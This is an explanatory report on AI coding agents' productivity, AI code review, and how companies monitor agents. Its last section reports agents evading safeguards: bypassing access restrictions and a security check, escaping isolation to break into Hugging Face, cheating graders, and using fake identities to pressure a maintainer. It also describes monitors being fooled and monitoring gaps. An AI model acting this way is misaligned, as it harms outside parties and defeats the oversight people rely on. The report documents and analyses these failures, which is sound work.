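All four projects also started with a lot of earlier human work. Sumner had Bun's test suite, Carlini had GCC, and the research teams had public datasets and benchmarks. Porting a program is unusually easy to specify, because the old program shows what the new one should do. A team building a new kind of product would have to write most of its tests first, and might not know what it wanted until it had tried an early version.

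The total human time spent on the four projects is hard to estimate. Sumner reports spending three hours on preparation and monitoring closely for most of 11 days. The other accounts describe a lot of work on tests and environments but don't give total hours. For a single project, designing the check could take more time than the agents saved, though a check would be worth much more if a team used it many times.

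These projects are also a selected sample. Wen and colleagues note that researchers usually publish their successes and leave out promising ideas that failed. If 20 teams tried something this ambitious and four succeeded, readers might see only the four successes. Sumner didn't expect the port to work when he began, and if he had given up after a week, he might never have written about it. Carlini is a partial exception, since he describes what earlier models couldn't do and where his own attempt stopped.

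## How much faster do engineers who use AI get finished work done?

AI increases the amount of code engineers write much more than the amount of software they finish. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent but their software releases by only 30 percent. Engineers can also badly misjudge the benefit. In a 2025 trial, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

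To measure a speed-up, researchers need to know how long the same work would have taken without AI. An engineer does each task only once, so she can only guess at that time. Researchers can estimate it better by randomly choosing which tasks people do with AI, or by comparing people who start using AI with similar people who don't.

### The 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each of 246 real tasks. The tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, took two hours on average. The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and had contributed to them for an average of five years.

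For each task, the developer first forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether she could use it. Those who could use AI mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers defined the effect as:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

S was 19 percent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, after adjusting for small differences in difficulty between the two groups of tasks. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes when the developer could use it. The developers had forecast 76 minutes, and after the study they still thought AI had reduced the time to 80. Economists had predicted 61 minutes and machine learning experts 62.

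The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they broadly knew which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged the effect of AI on those times. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem faster, although the trial didn't test that explanation.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also knew their projects so well that the AI helped them less, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down.

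With AI, the developers also wrote 47 percent more lines of code for each hour a task was forecast to take. Because the tasks took longer with AI, the increase per hour actually worked was roughly a quarter. A manager who measured speed by counting lines would have mistakenly concluded that AI was making them faster.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. AI may help much more on a new project, or when the engineer doesn't know the code. The trial also used tools that are now old, so it provides little evidence about today's agents.

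### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help. The original developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect in either group.

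METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because developers had come to depend on AI. More of them declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to decline. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

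Holding back even one such task can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each without AI, and AI cuts the time for each by 10 percent. She also has one task that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. If she submits only the nine smaller tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10 percent. Across all ten, AI would cut her time from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of 52 percent.

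Some developers also didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran agents in the background while doing unrelated work, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the results are probably a lower bound on the speed-up, but only very weak evidence of its size.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses records of work by seven of its technical staff to estimate that Claude Code reduced the time they needed for the tasks they used it on in January by a factor of about 1.5 to 13. This method has the opposite bias, because it covers only the tasks that people chose to give to an agent. METR's analyst treats the results as a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

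Epoch AI had language models estimate how long changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex would take an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of the days worked by 41 core contributors contained more than 24 hours of work by these estimates, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Nobody could have done that much alone in a day, but without AI these engineers might not have attempted all of it.

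### Work that nobody would have done otherwise

This problem affects surveys too. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and distinguished speed from value. Speed compares the time a person spent on her tasks with the time the same tasks would have taken without AI. Value is how much more useful AI makes her work as a whole. The two can differ when AI changes what people choose to do, for example by making it quick to build an interactive dashboard.

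According to ClawdBytes' *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Tech Worker Productivity* (2026), a summary of the survey, the median worker reported being three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew how often people overestimate these gains. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of even the lower figure.

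Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR explain why such numbers differ. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, they argue that the gain in value is between the speed-up on the tasks people used to do and the speed-up on the tasks they do now.

Suppose an engineer used to spend 36 hours a week on her main project and four hours building one dashboard. AI doesn't help with the project, but it makes dashboards ten times faster to build, so she now builds ten of them in the same four hours. Her old week's work would take 36.4 hours with AI instead of 40, a speed-up of 1.1. Her new week's work would have taken 76 hours without AI, a speed-up of 1.9. The true gain depends on what the nine extra dashboards are worth, and before she had AI, she didn't think they were worth four hours each.

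### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues avoid relying on developers' own estimates by studying the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They cover three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a whole task alone and report back when it is done.

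People often start using a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so comparing their activity before and after could exaggerate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each new user with another developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. To ensure that both people were in an active period, they required the matched developer to have proposed a change to a project on that earlier date. Using the previous year also makes it less likely that the matched developer was using AI without the researchers' knowledge. The researchers then measured how much each person's activity changed from their own earlier average, and subtracted the matched developer's change from the new user's.

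The two groups had followed similar trends before the tool arrived, which supports the comparison. The researchers also tried the method on tools without AI. New subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, were busier at first but showed no lasting gain. New users of Docker, which packages software, had a lasting gain of about 23 percent in commits, which are saved sets of related changes to code. That is far below the gain from AI agents. Because activity jumps when people first try a tool, the main results use weeks 21 to 30 after adoption:

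| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Changes proposed for review | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

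The gains shrink as the work gets closer to a finished product. Lines of code increase about 17-fold, partly because agents write wordier code. Coding activity, measured in commits, increases 180 percent. Releases increase 30 percent, but that figure covers only autocomplete and interactive agents, because the researchers couldn't isolate autonomous agents' contribution.

The drop from 180 to 30 percent may also exaggerate how much work stalls before release. The release figures include only developers who had released something in the weeks before they adopted the tool, as 2,800 of the study's 17,346 Claude Code users had. If those developers were already among the most active, AI probably changed their work less, because interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers but by 62 percent among the most active. Each release might also contain more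 than before, which a count of releases would miss.

The study's adopters started using these tools by the end of 2025. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the gain in commits rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out that November, so gains with this year's models may well be larger.

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether more software was reaching users. The number of new iPhone apps rose to about 100,000 in April 2026, from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025. New releases also increased in Google's Android store and the store for Chrome browser extensions. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of these stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79 to 86 percent.

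The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no time to discover them. The trends cover whole app stores, so they are weaker evidence about AI's effect than the comparison of developers. They also exclude software that companies build for themselves, which can be valuable even if nobody downloads it. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood quotes Demirer's explanation that people still have to do some technical tasks because AI isn't good at them.

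### Eight times the code at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The daily amount had been flat for the company's first four years and began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself, so AI is very likely the main cause. But Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

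The company also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so dashboards they wouldn't otherwise have built shouldn't inflate the answer. But people had to imagine working without AI, and some were badly out of practice. One employee said they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower than four times.

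Estimates at the company had been much lower a few months earlier. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they reported being 50 percent more productive on average. The number of changes merged per engineer had risen by 67 percent when the engineering teams adopted Claude Code. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so the jump from 1.5 times to four times isn't a reliable growth rate.

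In the earlier survey, staff estimated that nobody would have done 27 percent of their AI-assisted work without AI. Such work is hard to value. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were clearly useful, but they may not have been worth four years of an engineer's salary to Anthropic.

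Kwa (2026) tried to estimate what eight times as much code implies for research. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, and applied several standard economic models, which all implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa works at METR, but this is his personal view, and others there disagree with it. His assumption about the lines is also doubtful, given how much extra code AI produced in METR's own trial.

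### Amdahl's law

A job can speed up much less than its fastest part. Computer engineers describe this with Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share f of the original work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose an engineer needs 40 hours to finish a feature. She spends 32 hours writing and testing code, and eight deciding how the feature should work, reviewing it and preparing the release, so f is 0.8. If agents make the coding ten times faster, it takes 3.2 hours and the whole feature takes 11.2, so she finishes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the other eight hours would remain, so she could finish at most five times faster.

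Those eight hours were a fifth of the original job and are now 71 percent of the total. If she could halve them, the feature would take 7.2 hours, which is 5.6 times faster than the original job. Faster agents alone could not save her that much time.

She could also run several agents at once and do the human part of one feature while agents code the others. The agents' speed would then hardly matter, but each feature would still need eight hours of her time, so she could finish at most five in a 40-hour week. If the agents also created new work for her, such as four hours of corrections per feature, she could finish only about three.

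Amdahl's law also provides a check on Anthropic's numbers. A fourfold speed-up is possible only if AI greatly speeds up tasks that used to take at least three quarters of people's time. An eightfold speed-up would require those tasks to have taken at least seven eighths of it, which seems unlikely for engineers who also plan, review and attend meetings. If the speed-up was less than eightfold, some of the extra code must come from wordier programs or from work that people wouldn't have bothered with before.

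Demirer and colleagues use a more general version of the same idea, in which each stage of software development combines the output of the previous stage with human effort:

G = (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here A is the factor by which the previous stage's output grows, and G is the resulting growth at the next stage. The number θ is the weight of the previous stage's output, and σ measures how easily more of that output can replace human effort. When σ is one half, the formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, with θ in place of f and A in place of s.

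Demirer and colleagues estimate from the autocomplete results that θ is about 0.75 and σ about 0.25. With those values, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 59 percent, whereas Amdahl's law with the same weight would allow a fourfold increase. The model's limit is lower partly because it holds human effort at the later stages fixed. In practice, developers who save time on coding can spend some of it on review. The researchers call the model highly stylised and treat the estimates as suggestive.

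Autocomplete stays within the limit, since 228 percent more lines led to 51 percent more files. Interactive agents exceed it, with 187 percent more files. The researchers think this is because agents do some of the later work themselves, and they expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of the later stages. At Anthropic, human code review is now the bottleneck.

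## Who checks the code that agents write?

Other AI systems increasingly check the code that agents write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the share of code changes reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and most of the human reviews were approvals without a comment.

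### From the agent to the release

A finished change usually goes through several checks before it reaches users. The agent submits it as a pull request, a proposal that shows which lines would change and lets others comment. Automated tests run, and an AI reviewer, a person or both may read the change. Someone then merges it into the main code, or an automatic rule does, and the company deploys the new version. The like button shows what each check is good for:

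| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Behaviour that someone wrote a test for, such as a click that adds no like | Anything nobody thought to test, and code that works but is hard to maintain |
| AI review | Mistakes in the changed lines, such as counting a double click twice | Faults that depend on distant code, unwritten rules or a running system |
| Human review | A design or rule the owners don't want, such as letting users like their own posts | Subtle faults in long changes, especially when the reviewer is in a hurry |
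| Deployment to a few users | Crashes, slow pages and complaints | Slightly wrong counts, and security holes that nobody has used yet |

If the new version fails, engineers can revert the change, which restores the old code but doesn't undo what the new code has already done. If the like button has sent every user a thousand notifications, for example, reverting the change won't unsend them.

### Would people accept code that passes the tests?

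Human reviewers reject a lot of code that passes automated tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in existing projects and a program grades the fixes by running tests. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed these tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch.

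Because maintainers can be strict, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 percent of these. METR then divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68 percent, so that a rate of 34 percent would become 50. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Across the five models, scores based on the maintainers' verdicts averaged 24 percentage points lower than scores based on the tests.

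Some rejected patches didn't solve the problem, and others broke another part of the project. Many worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. METR also tried a looser standard, counting every patch that the maintainers rated at least 80 percent of the way to being acceptable. About 85 percent of the human patches met it, but the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores, so fussiness about small details doesn't explain the gap.

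The agents had one attempt, while a human developer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again, so METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, which improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. According to Anthropic, many of its staff now think Claude's code is about as good as their colleagues', though not all of them agree.

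Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI says developers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may fail a different but correct solution. METR had assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked 27 problems and found only one where the tests had failed a valid patch, so the assumption probably had little effect on its results.

### What an AI reviewer catches

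AI reviewers now find most of the bugs that people have caught or reported in open-source projects. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 review tasks from such projects for *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half, someone had reported it afterwards. The reviewing agent saw the change and the rest of the project, but nobody told it there was a bug.

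Counting only its first five comments, Claude Opus 5 found 79.6 percent of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent of those they had missed. Its average across the two groups was 72 percent, compared with 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took ten minutes.

The researchers calculate that people and Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1 percent of the benchmark's bugs. This number follows from the design, because people are counted as having caught every bug in one half and Opus 5 caught 64.2 percent of the other half. The remaining 18 percent got past both, and the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has found yet.

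The agents did up to 25.5 percent worse on 800 tasks from two large private codebases. Only 23 percent of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46 percent in the open-source tasks. Finding the others often requires knowing the project or running the program, but even Opus 5 ran code in fewer than a tenth of its steps. In *CR-Bench* (2026), another test of AI reviewers, all four agents missed every memory fault, a kind of bug that usually shows up only while a program is running.

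In the study by Yang and colleagues, human reviewers were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at finding severe bugs. A company that dropped human review could therefore end up with code that works but becomes harder to change over time.

At Anthropic, where human review has become a bottleneck, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. When the company ran the reviewer on its past code, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs.

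But the other two thirds would still have reached users. If Anthropic merged eight times as much code, with as many such bugs per line as before, and the reviewer caught a third of them, more than five times as many would get through, so the reviewer couldn't offset that much growth by itself.

Anthropic's analysis also isn't evidence for dropping human review. It covers only bugs that people missed, so it doesn't show how many bugs Claude would have missed that people caught.

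### When one AI system checks another

The analysis also tested Claude on code that Anthropic credits to its engineers. Claude now writes most of the company's code, so the reviewer increasingly checks work by a model like itself. This matters because a second check helps most when it misses different bugs from the first. If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of bugs, 9 percent get past both when their misses are independent, compared with 30 percent when they miss the same bugs.

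Different AI reviewers miss some of the same security flaws. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight models 265 real changes to programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL, each containing a known security flaw. The models found between 32.5 and 78.1 percent of the flaws, and the best four each found about three quarters. If those four had missed flaws independently, all four would have missed only about one of the 265, but all eight models missed the same 23.

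The overlap means that adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect. It doesn't prove that AI systems share a special weakness, because some flaws are harder to find and people had merged all of these changes too. *PROBE* (2026) found a similar pattern when coding agents searched whole projects for bugs. Most of the bugs they reported were real, but different agents reported similar kinds, and the agents found under 1 percent of the bugs that maintainers later fixed.

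In 68 percent of the misses in the security study, the agent flagged a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A person who knows the code might use that warning to find the real problem. If another agent fixes only what the first agent described, the warning may disappear while the flaw remains.

An AI reviewer also needs information about the purpose of a change. In the bug-finding study, Yang and colleagues saw reviewing agents rely on misleading descriptions and code comments. When one agent writes both the code and its description, any misunderstanding of the request will probably appear in both.

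### Twice as many changes at one company

At the company that He and colleagues studied, review changed as the amount of code grew quickly. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a "2x mandate", a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month, within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

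By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Part of this increase was a company-wide rise that the researchers couldn't tie to AI use. In their main estimate, a developer's own use of AI is linked to 1.46 times as many pull requests.

The researchers call their results an "upper envelope" because the conditions were unusually good. The company was young and keen on AI, had many new codebases and did not limit spending on AI tools. In its older codebases, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

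The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The table applies the company's review rates to 100 pull requests before the mandate and to the corresponding 310 by April 2026.

| What people did | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
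| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number they approved without comment almost tripled, and the number that got no human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Reviewing did not get faster. Among merged pull requests that got comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the growth began. The company kept up by carefully reviewing a smaller share of its code.

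### Approval without understanding

An approval without comments can mean that the reviewer read the change carefully and found nothing wrong, or that they glanced at it and clicked a button. The record looks the same either way. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

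They also studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no detected use of AI, the same as in early 2024. But human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46 percent of their earlier level, and to 36 percent for pull requests with signs of AI use.

Reviewers may have left fewer comments per line because there was more code to review, not because they became careless. The median regular contributor was submitting 183 percent more code, so reviewers may have written about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as many lines. This would match the pattern at the company with the mandate, where the typical reviewer's comments stayed level while the amount of code multiplied.

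Review was much rarer for accounts that submit pull requests in bulk, at under 30 percent. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that 79 percent of merged pull requests made by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Review practices vary a lot between projects, so a single review rate for "AI code" would mean little.

Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing people's understanding directly, an idea that is still untested. Independent auditors would choose pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. If people couldn't explain a quarter of their work, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces would reveal at least one failure 99 percent of the time.

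### Why did reverts stay flat?

Less human review did not seem to let more bad code reach users at the company that He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, and the share that people merged stayed fairly steady, going from 91 to 85 percent.

Quality may really have held up. AI reviewers were reading most changes by then and may have caught what people no longer looked for. The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair their own AI-written code soon after merging it. In the week after merging it, developers were more likely to open a bug fix than after other changes, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same amount, so they seem to have been busier in general.

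The revert rate depends on how many changes are faulty and what share of the faulty changes people notice and revert. It is 2 percent if 4 percent of changes are faulty and people revert half of them, and also if 6 percent are faulty and people revert a third.

People usually notice a fault that takes down a website, no matter who reviewed the code, so steady revert numbers are good evidence against a surge of serious failures. They are much weaker evidence against a rise in subtle faults, such as a slightly wrong count, because people are less likely to recognise these in code they have never read.

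Engineers may also revert less because agents have made bugs easier to fix. With AI, bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6 times and reverts only 1.4 times, as one would expect if people were patching new faults instead of undoing the changes that caused them. But they may also have been fixing old bugs that nobody previously had time for, and the researchers couldn't tell which. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they don't rule out slower damage.

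A blind check of old and new code could settle much of this. Experts would look for faults in a random sample of merged changes from before and after the mandate, without knowing which period each came from. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of faulty changes from 4 to 8 percent, they would need about 550 changes from each period. For a rise from 4 to 6 percent, they would need about 1,900 from each.

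The company could also trace each known fault to the change that caused it, then record who reviewed that change and how long the fault went unnoticed. Chan and colleagues have proposed reviews of this kind. If people are seeing less, faults should go unnoticed for longer and be more common in changes that nobody commented on. To compare AI review with human review fairly, the company would have to choose at random which changes skip human review. Otherwise AI review would look better than it is, because companies tend to skip human review for their safest changes.

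## Who watches agents while they work, and what has gone wrong?

Other AI systems do most of the watching. In August 2026, an automated monitor at Anthropic checked more than a billion agent decisions, while only about 50 cases a week reached a person. That summer, agents in tests run by OpenAI and by the UK government's AI Security Institute attacked or deceived outsiders. Neither organisation was monitoring those tests for such behaviour as they ran.

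### From approving each action to setting permissions

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93 percent of these requests and pay less attention to them over time. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may be harmless, and a careful user could approve 93 percent while refusing the dangerous ones. A user who approved the same share at random would stop only about 7 percent of the dangerous requests.

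According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic's study of its own staff found that agents spent 80 percent of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to reply.

A user can turn off permission requests, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. The user can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its commands can reach, but then someone has to configure each new ability the agent needs. Auto mode instead uses classifiers, automated systems that allow or block actions.

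Newer products combine these methods. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) describes an agent that uses a person's connected accounts while she is away. She must approve payments, deletions and potentially sensitive messages. A separate automated check compares every action with what she asked for, and a few actions, such as trading securities, are forbidden even with her approval. She therefore uses most of her judgment to set limits before the work starts.

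### A billion decisions and 50 cases a week

Anthropic published its monitoring figures in the same post as its Automation Index. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An online monitor checks all of these agents' actions before they take effect, usually within seconds, and can block them. A separate offline monitor reads records of the work afterwards. Mint gives these figures:

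| What the monitors did | How often |
|---|---|
| Analysed a decision before it took effect | More than 1 billion times in August |
| Blocked a decision | About 1 in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in the month |
| Flagged a transcript afterwards for more automated review | About 100,000 a week |
| Escalated a case to people | About 50 a week |

About one in 2,000 flagged transcripts reaches a person. People could not do the online monitor's job at this scale. At ten seconds each, checking a billion decisions in a month would take about 17,000 people working full-time, roughly five times Anthropic's staff.

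The figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitors missed, because a monitor that misses most of them can block as many decisions as one that catches most. Suppose 2,000 of the billion decisions were harmful. At a rate of one block per 47,000 decisions, or about 21,000 blocks in total, a monitor that caught 1,800 harmful actions would have missed 200 and raised about 19,200 false alarms. One that caught 200 would have missed 1,800 and raised about 20,800 false alarms.

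### What could the monitors miss?

To estimate how much a monitor misses, a company has to test it on actions it already knows are harmful. OpenAI and Anthropic write synthetic attacks, which are made-up records of an agent misbehaving, and check whether their monitors flag them. But *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, published before the August figures, points out that Anthropic didn't report how many of these records got through the later filters to a human reviewer. If the first monitor flagged 90 percent and the filters discarded half of those, reviewers would see only 45 percent.

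Monitors also miss problems in activity they don't read, and reading everything is expensive. Real-time classifiers can add more than 20 percent to the cost of running a model, according to an Anthropic finding cited in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026). Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which uses data up to mid-July, shows that its offline monitors read only samples of some internal traffic. A commentary on that report (ai.rud.is, 2026) gives a sampling rate of 25 percent for the more consequential actions of common coding agents.

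The monitoring rate for some other traffic was 0.2 percent. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), this traffic included security tests in which Claude models had broken into real systems. If ten records showed an attack, a monitor that read a random 0.2 percent of all the records would have about a 2 percent chance of seeing at least one of the ten.

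Outside reviewers have found faults in both companies' monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, tested OpenAI's monitoring in July and August and found that it may not have reviewed about 10 percent of the coding-agent traffic it was supposed to cover between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems they identified. At Anthropic, David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of the monitoring in March and fooled the monitors with very basic attempts at manipulation. METR concluded in October that the risk at Anthropic was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards.

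Many monitors also rely on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. This helps only while the reasoning reveals what the agent is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an agent misbehaving and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected. If agents' reasoning became less informative, a monitor might block fewer actions, and the drop could be mistaken for better behaviour.

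### Agents that went beyond their instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one internal test, it had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps, and it succeeded. Its instructions were to post the result only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the public benchmark's instructions said to submit results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they hit the restrictions on outside access, but this one spent an hour finding a way past them and then posted the result on GitHub.

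OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it.

In another task, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security check blocked it, the model bypassed the check and described the workaround in its comments to the user. OpenAI notes that each step in a sequence like this can look acceptable on its own.

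The attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, was much more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of security challenges in which an agent must exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got past the isolation, set up a shared message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions.

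Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most of the agents had already gotten the right answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

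Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents refused to take part in the attack. Another stopped because it thought the attack was unauthorised, but continued after treating a different agent's "GO" on the message board as permission.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or didn't act on. In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the affected service, which erased the messages, but the people in charge didn't yet know that the board existed. The agents soon made a new one.

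Later that month, the British institute, UK AISI, ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI hasn't found any resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

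Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Because the runs weren't independent, a count of nine doesn't imply that Mythos 5 behaves this way a fifth of the time.

### Finishing a task by unacceptable means

An agent can fail by not finishing a task, or by finishing it in a way that nobody authorised. If the owners of the discussion website ask for a report on who uses the like button, an agent without permission to read the user database might stop and say so. Another might find an administrator's password in an old file, use it and deliver an accurate report. A success rate would count the first run as a failure and the second as a success.

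This differs from the reward hacks that METR looks for, because the agent really does the work. OpenAI's long-running model had found a real improvement in training, so a reviewer who checked only that result would have had no reason to mark the run as a failure.

Longer runs make the problem worse partly because they give an agent more chances to exceed its permissions. If each action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, a run of 50 actions would include a violation about 0.5 percent of the time, and a run of 5,000 actions about 39 percent of the time. This assumes the chance stays constant, but OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions on long runs. A persistent agent also tries more ways around an obstacle, and hours may pass before anyone looks at what it did.

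More persistent models may also score better. Suppose one agent completes 60 of 100 tasks and stops on the other 40, while another completes 70, five of them by doing things it wasn't allowed to do. The second still has more legitimate successes, 65 to 60. Whether it is the better choice depends on how much damage the five violations did, which these counts don't measure.

### How far did the test conditions cause this?

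Several of these incidents happened in tests where the usual safeguards were off or the instructions were wrong. Those conditions matter for judging the risk to ordinary users, but they explain some of the incidents much better than others.

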